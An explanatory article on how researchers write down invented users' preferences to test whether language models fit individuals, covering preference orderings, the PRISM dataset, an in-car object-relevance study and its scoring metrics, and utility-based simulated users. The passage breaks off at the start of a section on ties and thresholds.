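# Synthetic Personal Preferences as Ground Truth for Testing Whether AI Systems Fit Individual Users

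## What a person's preferences look like when written down

Synthetic personal preferences are preferences that researchers write down for an invented user so that they can test how well an AI system serves that user. The systems tested are mostly language models, programs that produce text in reply to a prompt, used either as chatbots or to choose what a product recommends. A tester can mark a model's factual answers against a key, because the capital of France is Paris no matter who asks. But whether an assistant suits a user depends on what that user prefers, so somebody has to find out or stipulate those preferences before a tester can mark the assistant.

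People also agree more about the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness in a model than about the importance of alignment with values. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to rate how important various qualities of a language model were to them, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Alignment with values averaged 54, and the ratings formed nearly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26.

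Economists and decision theorists use "preference" more narrowly than "liking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". A preference must belong to someone, which rules out "umbrellas are better in the rain". It must also compare two items, which rules out "she likes umbrellas". The comparative form suits testing well because an assistant that makes a suggestion also picks one item over others.

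### One person and the average

Developers ordinarily train their models on approval pooled from many people. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the pooled preference as an average over individual ones:

π_s(y | c) = E_u [ π_p(y | u, c) ]

Here y is a response, c the conversation it belongs to, and u a user. The term π_p is the weight that user u's preferences put on the response, and π_s is the mean of those weights over all users. Averaging removes u from the left-hand side, so π_s lacks the information needed to test personal fit. Guan and colleagues illustrate this loss with the question "What happens after death?" One of their imagined users wants measurable facts about the brain and organs, and another wants scripture and comfort. The generic answer surveys biological processes and religious beliefs, which is sensible when the user is unknown,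 but neither of these two users would have picked it.

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward function that takes a prompt, a response and a user, and returns a number for how well the response satisfies that user. Without the user as an input, the function would measure general quality.

Data can partly show how much individual variation an average hides. Kirk and colleagues had participants compare replies from several of 21 models. In their United States sample, the most popular model was people's top choice in at most 45% of the cases in which they saw it. That is above the 25% expected by chance with four models on show, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time. Stable differences between people don't explain all of this, because participants wrote their own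 prompts and a model can do badly on a particular one. But disagreement about the responses persisted when Kirk and colleagues looked at near-identical prompts from different people, such as a cluster around "Does God exist?" that included seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

### Five objects on a rainy trip

A small example from Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, is enough to introduce the definitions ("LLM" is short for large language model). Someone is about to travel in the rain, and an assistant can suggest one thing that will keep them dry. The candidates are an umbrella, a raincoat, a jacket, a laptop and a set of keys. The traveller would be equally glad of the umbrella or the raincoat, would take the jacket if neither were to hand, and has no use for the laptop or the keys as protection from rain:

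umbrella ~ raincoat ≻ jacket ≻ laptop ~ keys

The notation is built from one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. The traveller has a *strict preference* for x over y (x ≻ y) when x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. She is *indifferent* between them (x ~ y) when each is at least as good as the other. An *indifference set* is a group of options that she ranks as equally good. She has three: the umbrella and raincoat, the jacket alone, and the laptop and keys. The five objects form ten pairs, of which eight are strict preferences and two are ties.

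The relation must be complete and transitive to count as a *preference ordering*. *Completeness* requires that for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. *Transitivity* requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness excludes the answer "I can't compare these", which is easy to mistake for a tie. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomparable pair as "not equal but actually having no order". Since the umbrella ties with the raincoat and the raincoat beats the jacket, a tester can infer that the umbrella beats the jacket too. If the traveller were merely unable to compare the umbrella and the raincoat, the tester could infer nothing about the umbrella and the jacket. Sometimes a person who cannot compare two things would be able to after some thought, but in other cases reflection may not help. The Stanford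 Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Such cases rarely arise with rainwear, but they might in a conversation about religion or politics. A researcher who invents a user can stipulate that the user's preferences are complete.

Transitivity earns its place because a test needs right answers. Suppose the traveller preferred the umbrella to the raincoat, the raincoat to the jacket, and the jacket to the umbrella. Whichever of the three an assistant suggested, she would prefer another one on the list, and no suggestion could count as correct. (Whether real people's preferences meet either condition is an empirical matter.)

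A *choice function* turns an ordering into an answer key. It takes any non-empty selection of options and returns those the user would choose. The usual rule returns every option that is at least as good as everything else on offer. From umbrella and jacket it returns the umbrella; from jacket, laptop and keys, the jacket; from umbrella, raincoat and keys, both the umbrella and the raincoat. Five objects allow 31 non-empty selections, and the one-line ordering above determines the user's choice from each. This is useful because an assistant in a real car or kitchen will seldom find all five objects available.

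Two simpler formats are widely used, but Karnysheva and colleagues show that neither captures this traveller's preferences. A yes/no relevance label marks the umbrella and the raincoat as relevant and the other three objects as irrelevant. A strict ranking orders all five without ties: raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys. The formats match her preferences for only some selections.

| On offer | The traveller's choice | Choice by relevance label | Choice by strict ranking |
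|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, jacket | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella |
| jacket, keys | jacket | either | jacket |
| umbrella, raincoat | either | either | raincoat |

The label preserves both of her ties but loses two of her eight strict preferences, jacket over laptop and jacket over keys. Counting the jacket as relevant would instead tie it with the umbrella, because two levels cannot represent three indifference sets. The ranking preserves all eight strict preferences but breaks both ties. Across all 31 selections, the label reproduces her choice exactly in 28 and the ranking in 22.

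Those totals don't show that the label is the better format. An assistant that relies on the label may offer house keys to a user who is getting wet, while one that relies on the ranking always proposes the raincoat over the umbrella, and she is happy with a raincoat. The false preference becomes a problem when she already has the umbrella and the assistant still urges her to fetch the raincoat. How much a broken tie matters depends on the application, which is why Karnysheva and colleagues use one metric for strict preferences alone and another that also counts ties.

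A broken tie does more harm in the answer key. If a researcher records the traveller's preferences as a strict ranking with the raincoat first, a system that suggests the umbrella loses a point even though she likes both equally. The lost point will look like the system's fault, because the score doesn't show that the error is in the key.

Strict rankings and yes/no labels together cannot express most of the possible orderings of five objects. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 strict rankings, but 541 orderings if ties are allowed, according to the entry *Fubini numbers* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Yes/no labels can express 31 of the 541 (the 30 with exactly two indifference sets, plus the one in which everything ties). Neither format can express the remaining 390, which include the traveller's. Ten objects have about 3.6 million strict rankings and more than 102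 million orderings if ties are allowed.

### The situation and the other options on offer

The traveller's ordering applies to a rainy trip. On her way to the office on a dry weekday, she might well rank laptop ~ keys ≻ jacket ≻ umbrella ~ raincoat. The ordering differs because the *context*, the situation in which she chooses, is different, not because she has changed her mind. A faithful description of her preferences therefore needs one ordering for each context.

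Xie and colleagues treat preferences as dependent on the occasion as well as the person. Guan and colleagues likewise note that a user may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual talk. They also observe that most studies hold a user's preferences constant across contexts, because anything else is complicated to build. This simplification limits what a test can detect. If the answer key contained only the user's rainy-day ordering, an assistant that had learned "this user likes umbrellas" and suggested one every day, even in dry weather, would still get full marks.

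Statisticians who study rankings use the word "context" differently. Li and colleagues call preferences context-dependent when they vary with the *choice set*, the collection of options on offer. Their definition compares two procedures. In one, a person ranks only the items in a small set. In the other, she ranks every item, and the researcher then removes those outside the set. Her preferences are context-independent if, for every set, both procedures produce the same rankings with the same probabilities. This definition does not consider circumstances such as weather, so a person can rank items quite differently in wet and dry weather and still have context-independent preferences in each.

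The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a choice that depends on which other options are available. Erna is a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the bowl or no dessert. She declines the apple out of politeness, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. No preference ordering can produce both choices, because the first requires her to strictly prefer no dessert to the apple, while the second requires the apple to be at least as good as no dessert. In another case, a visitor happily stays at a friend's house for tea but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the extra option.

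Both people violate a condition that choice theorists call property α, which requires that an option someone chooses from a large set remain among her choices from any smaller set that contains it. Choices that follow from a preference ordering always satisfy property α, so a constructed user who chooses by such an ordering will never behave like Erna. A researcher can represent Erna's behaviour with an ordering by describing the options more finely, with "the last apple" and "an apple when there is other fruit" as separate items. But her choice from one set then predicts less about her choice from another, and that kind of prediction was the main reason to use an ordering.

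### The parts of a test

Any test of whether a system fits a particular user has four parts. The *reference preferences* are the ones the test treats as the truth about the user. The *evidence* is any information the system is given about the user, such as a profile, past conversations or earlier choices, though there may be none. The system's *choice* is the option it picks, the ranking it produces or the answer it writes. The *scorer* compares that choice with the reference preferences and returns a number.

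An example in Guan and colleagues' survey illustrates most of this. The evidence about the user is that she has an MBA and five years in consulting, once complained that an explanation of quantum computing was too theoretical, and twice chose practical tips over background history, first for a trip to Japan and then for public speaking. She then asks how best to understand blockchain. One candidate response discusses distributed ledgers and cryptographic hashing, and the other compares a blockchain to a shared notebook that everyone has a copy of. In the reference preference, the notebook response ranks higher. A system that infers "prefers practical explanations" and picks the notebook response agrees with the reference, and scoring this small example requires checking only that one pair.

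A system can score badly because it misread good evidence, because the evidence was too thin for anyone to work out what the user wanted, because the reference preferences are wrong, or because the scorer is crude. High scores can also mislead. If the evidence contains nothing about the individual, a system can do well only to the extent that the user is typical, so the test measures common sense about people in general. The rainy trip would have this weakness as a test of personal fit, since nearly everyone would rather have an umbrella than a laptop in the rain.

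The scorer is often a language model that reads a description of the user and judges how well a response would suit that person. Xie and colleagues say that most evaluation in this field relies on such judges and on rule-based metrics, and that both simulate user satisfaction. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own descriptions and rules.

The main obstacle to collecting reference preferences from real people is the labour involved. Karnysheva and colleagues' in-car study covers 40 objects and 23 contexts. A person who judged every pair of objects in every context would make 17,940 comparisons, which would take about 25 hours at five seconds each, and the result would describe only that person. Xie and colleagues report that research on personal fit relies heavily on simulated users instead. A *constructed user* is one whose preferences researchers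 have specified, also called a "synthetic user", "simulated user" or "model user".

Researchers specify a synthetic user's preferences in three main ways. They can sort the options by hand, for each context, into indifference sets, which are groups of options the user likes equally. They can write a utility function, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. Or they can write a persona that describes the user's traits, background and tastes, and have a language model answer as that person would.

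### PRISM, the main human dataset

Researchers who want to compare the users they construct with real people most often turn to PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in November and December 2023. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first filled in a survey about their background, their experience with language models and the qualities they wanted in one. Each also wrote a short description of their own values and a set of instructions for how a model should behave. Of the participants, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for two conversations on any topic, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial in their community.

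In the opening turn of a conversation, up to four models replied to the participant's prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which offered two replies at every later turn for the participant to rate. Each score is linked to an anonymised participant's profile, so the data can be used to answer questions about individuals. The scores also allow for ties, and Kirk and colleagues set a tie threshold of 5 points when they turned the scores into rankings of models.

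The sample includes groups matched to census figures for the United Kingdom and the United States, but as a whole it leans White, Western and educated. Everyone in it speaks English and does paid online tasks. The models date from 2023 and had instructions to keep replies to 50 words or fewer.

For work on individual users, the small amount of data per person is probably a bigger constraint. The average participant held between five and six conversations and rated about 49 replies, in a session of about 70 minutes paid at £9 an hour. Participants chose their own topics, so two people seldom rated the same replies, and no participant ranked one large set of options from top to bottom. Rating four replies in an opening turn gives one of 75 possible orderings, counting ties, and the next conversation starts again with different replies. The survey does not make up for this, because the importance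 participants gave to qualities beforehand correlated only weakly with their ratings of the same qualities after a conversation.

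## Sorting objects by hand for each situation: an in-car study

A researcher who invents a user can write the answer key by sorting the options into piles, which is far quicker than judging them pair by pair. In April 2025, Karnysheva and colleagues at Saarland University and Mercedes-Benz used such a key to test language models as the decision-maker behind a car's voice assistant.

Their assistant uses object detection to identify what is in the vehicle, then picks the object that matters most for the trip. If a driver is heading to a park where it is raining and the car contains no umbrella, the assistant could remind her to pack one. If she has brought a raincoat, she doesn't need an umbrella, so the assistant could compliment her on the raincoat instead.

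### Forty objects in up to four piles

The 40 objects are personal belongings that people might have in a car, and the 23 contexts include destinations and weather conditions. The constructed user has at most four indifference sets in each context, with an average of 3.56.

Each object is placed in one pile per context, which makes 40 placements per context and 920 in total. Two objects in the same pile tie, and otherwise the one in the higher pile is preferred, so the 920 placements determine the preferences for all 17,940 pairs. At five seconds per decision, sorting takes about 77 minutes, compared with 25 hours for judging the pairs one by one. Sorting also guarantees that the preferences are complete and transitive, whereas a person who judges the 780 pairs in a context separately will probably create a few cycles.

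The drawback of sorting objects into piles is that the answer key is coarse. Even four equal piles of ten leave 180 of a context's 780 pairs tied, and unequal piles leave more. Unequal piles are likely, since most of what people carry in a car has nothing to do with rain.

Some of those ties may not be real, either. Someone who picks out the useful objects and leaves the rest in a heap hasn't compared the objects in the heap with each other. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in surveys where respondents name the three sources they trust most out of seven. Such an answer places each of the three above each of the other four but doesn't order the four, so an analyst who records the four as tied adds information the respondent didn't give. A researcher can stipulate that an invented driver is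 indifferent among everything in the bottom pile. But then a system that ranks the keys above the laptop on a rainy trip loses points, even though a real driver might well agree with it because rain can damage a laptop.

### Getting an ordering out of a language model

To compare a model with this key, a tester has to infer the model's own ordering of the 40 objects from its answers. Karnysheva and colleagues compare five methods for doing this. In the *pointwise* method, the model gives one object at a time a whole-number score for relevance, and objects with equal scores tie. In the *listwise* method, the model puts all 40 objects in order in a single reply, so there are no ties.

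In *Pairwise-Test*, *Pairwise-Score* and *Pairwise-SCC*, the model receives a context and two objects and has to name the more relevant object. Most of the prompts also allow the reply "none" if neither is preferable. A model's answer can depend on which object comes first, so the researchers ask about each pair twice, once in each order. This takes 1,560 questions per context, compared with 40 for Pointwise and one for Listwise. If the model picks the umbrella over the jacket both times, the umbrella wins. If it contradicts itself, or replies "none" in either order, the pair counts as a tie.

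Such answers need not be transitive. Pairwise-Test uses them as they are, which Karnysheva and colleagues assume many developers do. Pairwise-Score gives each object one point for every object it beats and half a point for every object it ties with. Objects with the same total tie. Pairwise-SCC draws an arrow from each object to every object it beats or ties with, then divides the objects into *strongly connected components*, the largest possible groups in which one can get from any object to any other by following arrows. All the objects in a component tie.

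A mistake affects these two repairs very differently. In the earlier example, the traveller's ordering for a rainy trip is umbrella ~ raincoat ≻ jacket ≻ laptop ~ keys. Suppose a model agrees with her on nine of the ten pairs, but when asked to choose between the umbrella and the keys, it names whichever is listed first. That contradiction counts as a tie, which adds an arrow from the keys back to the umbrella and creates a loop from umbrella to jacket to keys to umbrella. The raincoat and the laptop join the loop through their own ties, so this one bad answer makes Pairwise-SCC put all five objects in one component and treat them as tied.

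Pairwise-Score handles the same answers better. The raincoat gets 3.5 points, the umbrella 3, the jacket 2, the keys 1 and the laptop 0.5. This preserves all eight of the traveller's strict preferences but breaks both of her ties, because the tied objects' totals differ by half a point. With 40 objects there are 79 possible totals between 0 and 39, so two objects the user likes equally will often get slightly different totals. Pairwise-Score is therefore likely to produce too many indifference sets and Pairwise-SCC too few.

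### Scoring strict preferences and ties

Karnysheva and colleagues score the resulting orderings in two ways. *Strict preference overlap* (SPO) is the share of the user's strict preferences that the system reproduces:

SPO = 1 − (strict preferences of the user that the system lacks) / (all strict preferences of the user)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A system fails to match a user's strict preference if it reverses the pair or ties it, and both failures count the same. The formula excludes pairs that the user ties.

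The *Kendall distance with penalty* covers ties as well:

K^(p) = D + p · W

D is the number of pairs that the user and the system rank in opposite orders. W is the number of pairs that only one of them ties. The penalty p lies between 0 and 1. Lower distances are better. Ronald Fagin and colleagues introduced the measure for rankings with ties. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) defines it over unordered pairs, so umbrella–jacket and jacket–umbrella count as one pair.

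The penalty p sets how bad a one-sided tie is compared with a reversal. At p = 0 a one-sided tie adds nothing to the distance, so an assistant that ties all its options would be at distance zero from every possible user. At p = 1 it is as bad as getting the pair backwards. There is also a mathematical reason to keep p at one half or above, because a detour should not be shorter than the direct route. The distance from "umbrella over jacket" to "jacket over umbrella" is 1 directly and 2p by way of a tie, so 2p must be at least 1. Cicirello (2019), in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, reports the general result from Fagin and colleagues that K^(p) is a proper metric for p from 0.5 to 1 and is not a distance at p = 0.

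Karnysheva and colleagues set p = 0.5. They present the penalty as a choice that depends on the application, but their value also has theoretical support. Doubling K^(0.5) gives the distance that John Kemeny proposed in 1959, in which a reversal adds 2 and a one-sided tie adds 1. According to Romano and colleagues, Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that this is the only measure that satisfies a short list of axioms, including that it is a metric and that renaming the objects doesn't change it. Some methods for combining rankings instead penalize a one-sided tie as much as a reversal, which corresponds to p = 1.

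The traveller's ordering for the rainy trip shows how the two scores behave.

| Assistant's ordering | Her 8 strict preferences: kept / tied / reversed | Her 2 ties: kept | SPO | Distance (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes: umbrella and raincoat above the rest | 6 / 2 / 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Strict ranking in the right order | 8 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything tied | 0 / 8 / 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
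| Full reversal | 0 / 0 / 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

SPO gives the strict ranking a perfect score, even though that ranking breaks both of her ties. It gives zero to both the assistant that ties everything and the one that gets everything backwards, though a driver would find the backwards one far more annoying. The distance gives those two different scores, but it gives the same score to the two-class assistant and the strict ranking, which have quite different faults.

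### What the models scored

The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2. Karnysheva and colleagues averaged each model's SPO over the contexts in which it gave valid replies. The number in brackets is how many of the 23 contexts were valid.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-Score | 0.85 (23) | 0.84 (23) | 0.68 (23) |
| Pairwise-SCC | 0.14 (23) | 0.11 (23) | 0.01 (23) |
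| Pairwise-Test | 0.80 (21) | 0.76 (23) | 0.21 (23) |
| Pointwise | 0.67 (23) | 0.58 (23) | 0.54 (23) |
| Listwise | 0.94 (7) | 0.83 (2) | – (0) |

Listwise with GPT-4 has the highest score, but that score comes from only seven contexts, which may have been the easy ones. The most common failure was that the model did not return all 40 objects. Discarding these incomplete lists wastes information. A list that ranks 37 objects and omits three still orders 666 pairs, and it orders another 111 if the omitted objects are assumed to be less relevant than the ranked ones. Romano and colleagues describe ways to score rankings with missing items, with or without that assumption, and any of them would have made the evaluation of Listwise fairer.

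Pairwise-Score scored best among the methods that worked in every context. With GPT-4, it missed only 15% of the user's strict preferences in an average context. But part of its lead over Pointwise probably comes from the way SPO is calculated. Pairwise-Score divided the objects into an average of 24.5 indifference sets with GPT-4 and 18.4 with Gemini, while Pointwise produced about four with each. A random strict ranking gets half of the user's strict preferences right on average. A random ordering with four equal indifference sets gets only about 38%, because it ties nearly a quarter of the pairs and each tie counts as a miss. A system can therefore raise its SPO by guessing instead of tying, and it never loses any for splitting objects that the user likes equally.

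Llama 2's results for the three pairwise methods all come from the same prompt, which did not offer "none" as a reply, so its ties must have come from contradictory answers. Used directly, the answers reproduced 21% of the user's strict preferences. Adding up points for each object raised this to 68%, while grouping the objects into components lowered it to 1%. A plausible explanation is that Llama 2 often chose by position, which creates ties throughout the graph. Each tie can connect useful objects to useless ones. In the point totals, each tie adds half a point to both objects, so the consistent answers can still decide the order.

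Karnysheva and colleagues left two methods out of the distance calculation: Pairwise-Test, which doesn't guarantee an ordering, and Listwise, which often failed. All nine remaining combinations gave valid replies in all 23 contexts. Brackets show the average number of indifference sets where they report one.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-Score | 241.5 (24.5 sets) | 253.5 (6.56 sets) | 254.1 |
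| Pairwise-SCC | 170.7 (2.04 sets) | 167.4 (2.04 sets) | 176.9 (1.04 sets) |
| Pointwise | 191.6 (3.95 sets) | 208.0 (3.34 sets) | 182.1 |

The order of the methods has flipped. Pairwise-SCC is now best with every model and Pairwise-Score worst. Karnysheva and colleagues conclude that developers should use Pairwise-Score if only strict preferences matter, and Pairwise-SCC if ties matter too. (One figure in the table is odd. Gemini with Pairwise-Score used the same prompt as in the SPO experiment, yet the number of sets fell from 18.4 to 6.56, and there is no explanation for the change.)

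### The all-tied assistant

Llama 2's results with Pairwise-SCC are a strong reason to reject the advice to use it. The model produced an average of 1.04 sets, which is what results if a model ties all 40 objects in 22 contexts and splits them into two sets in the remaining one. Such an assistant would be as likely to offer a driver in the rain a laptop as an umbrella. The SPO of 0.01 reveals this problem, though the distance of 176.9 is within ten points of the best result in the study.

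Karnysheva and colleagues do not report the distance for an uninformative ordering, which is needed to judge whether 176.9 is good. Their only reference orderings are perfect agreement, at distance zero, and a full reversal of the user's preferences, which they put at 568 on average. They also mention an upper bound of 40² = 1,600, but that counts each of the 780 distinct pairs twice and pairs each object with itself.

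The missing baselines can be calculated from the formula. Let S be the user's average number of strict preferences per context, which leaves 780 − S ties. The table gives the resulting distances at p = 0.5 for two values of S. None of these distances appears in the paper.

| Ordering | Distance | If S = 568 | If S = 356 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything tied | S / 2 | 284 | 178 |
| Right order, every tie broken | (780 − S) / 2 | 106 | 212 |
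| Random strict ranking, on average | 390 | 390 | 390 |
| Full reversal | S | 568 | 356 |

Reversing an ordering leaves its ties unchanged and adds exactly one point of distance per strict preference, so a reversal distance of 568 should mean S = 568. Tying everything would then give a distance of 284, and Llama 2, which tied nearly everything, could not have scored 176.9. Gemini's reported distance with Pairwise-Score, 253.5, is too high. Gemini lacked 16% of the strict preferences, or about 91 pairs. Even if it had reversed all of those and broken every one of the user's ties, its distance would have been about 197.

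Pile sizes are another reason to doubt 568. With an average of 3.56 piles and never more than four, the user could have at most about 571 strict preferences per context, and only if the piles were as equal as possible in all 23 contexts. About a quarter or a third of the 40 objects would then be top choices for each trip.

The numbers do fit together if the reversal figure also includes half a point for each pair the user ties. Then S + 0.5 × (780 − S) = 568, which gives S = 356 strict preferences. Tying everything would score 178, almost exactly what Llama 2 scored, and Gemini's 253.5 becomes possible. Piles of 29, 4, 4 and 3 objects produce about 356 strict preferences, which looks much more like the sorting of a driver with a few useful things and a lot of clutter. This is a reconstruction from published averages, and only the orderings themselves could confirm it.

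If it is right, an assistant that ties everything would beat every Pairwise-Score and Pointwise result. The best distance in the table, 167.4, would be only 6% better than tying everything. Since most of its mismatches add only half a point each to the distance, 167.4 would correspond to more than 300 mismatched pairs out of 780, although Karnysheva and colleagues write that Pairwise-SCC avoids mismatches for the vast majority of pairs.

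An assistant that got every strict preference right but broke every tie would score 212, so it would also lose to one that tied every object. Choosing a different p does not help, because the penalty for tying everything is p times the number of strict preferences, and the penalty for breaking every tie is p times the number of ties. The assistant that ties everything therefore wins whenever the user has more ties than strict preferences. This favours assistants that make few distinctions when a user has one big pile of irrelevant objects.

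### Reporting the two kinds of pair separately

Reporting a few extra numbers would have prevented most of this confusion. The simplest is the distance of the all-tied ordering, which takes one line to compute from the key. Dividing a system's distance by this number gives a score where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than an ordering with no preferences. On the reconstructed figures, Gemini with Pairwise-SCC scores 0.94 and GPT-4 with Pairwise-Score scores 1.36. It would also help to report the distance for the right order with every tie broken, because a method like Listwise cannot do better than that.

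It would be better still to report the two kinds of pair separately. For the user's strict preferences, a tester can report what share the system keeps, turns into ties and reverses. For her ties, the tester can report the share it keeps. These are the columns in the table for the rainy trip, and they distinguish all four assistants there, which neither SPO nor the distance does alone. Averaging the two "kept" shares would lose this benefit. A full reversal, which keeps all the ties but no strict preferences, would average 0.5, the same as a perfect strict ranking, which keeps all the strict preferences but no ties.

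Both scores also treat all pairs and all contexts alike. Karnysheva and colleagues note that objects and contexts that come up more often could be weighted, and that measuring how often an assistant chooses correctly would require other metrics. That frequency arguably matters most for a product, because a driver with six things in the car notices whether the assistant picks the right one and won't care how it would have ranked two objects in the bottom pile.

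### A test of default judgement

The most important limitation for testing personal fit is that the prompts say nothing about the user. Each prompt gives a context and one or more objects, and asks how relevant the objects are to the context. A driver who hates umbrellas and a driver who always carries one would get the same suggestions from the same model. The test has reference preferences but gives the model no evidence of them, so it measures only the model's default judgement of relevance.

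That is still useful to a carmaker, because its assistant will have little information about a new driver. But the 0.85 for GPT-4 with Pairwise-Score isn't evidence that the model adapts to anyone. To test adaptation with the same materials, researchers would need at least two constructed users whose orderings differ in the same context, and prompts that include some information about each user.

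The key is also hard to assess. Karnysheva and colleagues do not say who wrote the orderings, how they decided on the piles, or whether any drivers checked them. They say that a human user would "arguably" have the preferences in the rainy trip example, which is reasonable for an umbrella and a laptop but less obvious for 40 objects in 23 contexts. If GPT-4 disagrees with 15% of the user's strict preferences, some of the disagreements may be errors in the key. The paper includes the prompts but not the orderings, so nobody else can check those cases.

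The choice of prompts probably also inflates the scores a little. Karnysheva and colleagues tried several wordings and reported the best-scoring one for each combination of method and model. They do not mention testing the chosen prompt on contexts that weren't used to select it.

The scores are out of date because the study used models from 2023 (a GPT-4 preview, the December version of Gemini Pro and a compressed version of Llama 2). Karnysheva and colleagues appear to have posted only one version of the paper, in April 2025, and there seems to be no rerun or follow-up with newer models. I expect later models to be much better at returning a list of 40 objects without losing any, and that alone could change the ranking of the methods. The problems with the two scores lie in their arithmetic, so they would also affect a rerun.

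### Preferences stored as attribute values

Other in-car datasets record preferences in a simpler form. *CarMem* is a set of synthetic conversations for testing whether a voice assistant remembers what a driver likes. Kirmayr, Stappen and colleagues (2025) created 100 user profiles that differ in age, location, ease with technology and style of speech, and gave each one ten preferences. Each preference is a value filed under a nested category, such as "Italian" under "points of interest > restaurant > favourite cuisine". The most detailed level has 41 categories, based on the functions drivers use most in an existing assistant. For each of the 1,000 preferences, GPT-4 wrote a conversation in which the driver reveals it.

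CarMem therefore supplies evidence about a particular user, which the study by Karnysheva and colleagues lacks. The assistant has to learn from the conversation that this driver likes Italian food, because it can't infer that from common sense about drivers in general. GPT-4o extracted exactly one preference from 82% of the conversations, none from 6% and more than one from 12%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted preferences that are correct with the share of true preferences that are found, was 0.94 for the four broadest categories and 0.78 for the 41 detailed ones. In most of its errors, GPT-4o confused categories with similar meanings.

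But the answer key contains much less about each preference. "Italian" is a yes/no label that separates one cuisine from all the others. A tester can't use it to work out whether the driver would rather have Thai or Greek if the nearest Italian restaurant is closed. Some categories allow several values, but the key doesn't show whether a driver with both "Italian" and "Thai" on file likes them equally.

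Habicht, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems*, treat preferences as conditions in a single request. Working with BMW, they built a dataset of 600 restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with deliberate faults. In one example, an imaginary driver in Berlin asks at 20:35 for a high-end French restaurant with a rating of at least 4.5. The recommended restaurant matches on cuisine, price and rating, but closed at 20:00. They tested 13 LLMs as judges of whether a recommendation fits the request. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached an F1 score of 0.99.

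Conditions like these are easy to check, and people validated the dataset, whereas it is unclear whether anyone validated the in-car orderings. The conditions also take the situation into account, since the same restaurant is a good answer at 19:00 and a bad one at 20:35. But they don't specify how to choose when no restaurant meets every condition. To rank an Italian restaurant rated 4.8 against a French one rated 4.4, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give cuisine relative to rating.

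## Generating preferences from a utility function

A *utility function* settles such trade-offs by giving every option a number. To build one for restaurants, a researcher describes each restaurant by a few features, such as cuisine and rating, and gives each invented user a weight for every feature. The researcher then multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the restaurant's utility. The user prefers the restaurant with the higher total. Unlike sorting a fixed set of objects into piles, this method also covers options added later, such as a restaurant that opens next year.

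### Two weights for a dinner

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) tests a method that picks a reply for a user after asking her to compare a few pairs of candidates. In the simplest test, GPT-4o wrote 20 suggestions for each of ten food questions, such as what to cook for dinner tonight, and rated each suggestion from −1 to 1 on spiciness and on how plant-based it was. The researchers then drew three users per question. Each user is a vector θ of two weights, one for spicy food and one for plant-based food, with length 3 and a random direction.

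u(dish) = θ₁ × spiciness + θ₂ × plant content

Take a user with a weight of −1.8 on spiciness and 2.4 on plant content. The ratings in this table are only illustrative.

| Dish | Spiciness | Plant content | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable risotto | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Vegetable curry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Roast chicken | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

She ranks risotto above curry and curry above chicken. The same two weights rank the other suggestions, and any other dish once someone has rated it.

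But a weighted sum can't represent a person who likes medium heat best. If the weight on spiciness is positive, hotter is always better, and if it is negative, milder is always better. When dishes are plotted by two features, a user's favourite always lies on the outer edge of the group, so a dish in the middle is never anyone's sole favourite. A researcher can fix this by adding a feature such as "distance from medium heat", but she has to think of it before building the users.

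### Choices with random error

A *choice rule* turns utilities into answers. The simplest rule always picks the option with the higher utility. The most common alternative is the *Bradley–Terry* rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the answer random, with odds that depend on the gap in utility:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

The utility gap between risotto and curry is 1.8, so the user picks risotto 86% of the time. She picks risotto over chicken 92% of the time. The gap between curry and chicken is only 0.6, so she picks curry 65% of the time. Equal utilities would give 50%. Errors are therefore most common when the user cares least about which dish she gets, roughly as one would expect of a person.

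Random answers can contradict each other. If a tester asks this user about all three pairs, her answers will form a cycle about 9% of the time. Her utilities stay the same, so her reference preferences are still complete and transitive. A tester should score a system against the utilities, not a single round of answers. Otherwise, a system that matched her utilities exactly would be marked wrong on curry versus chicken in 35% of tests.

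The direction of her weight vector determines how she ranks the dishes, and its length determines how consistently she picks the dish she ranks higher. Doubling both weights doesn't change her ranking, but it raises how often she picks curry over chicken from 65% to 77%.

### Ties and thresholds

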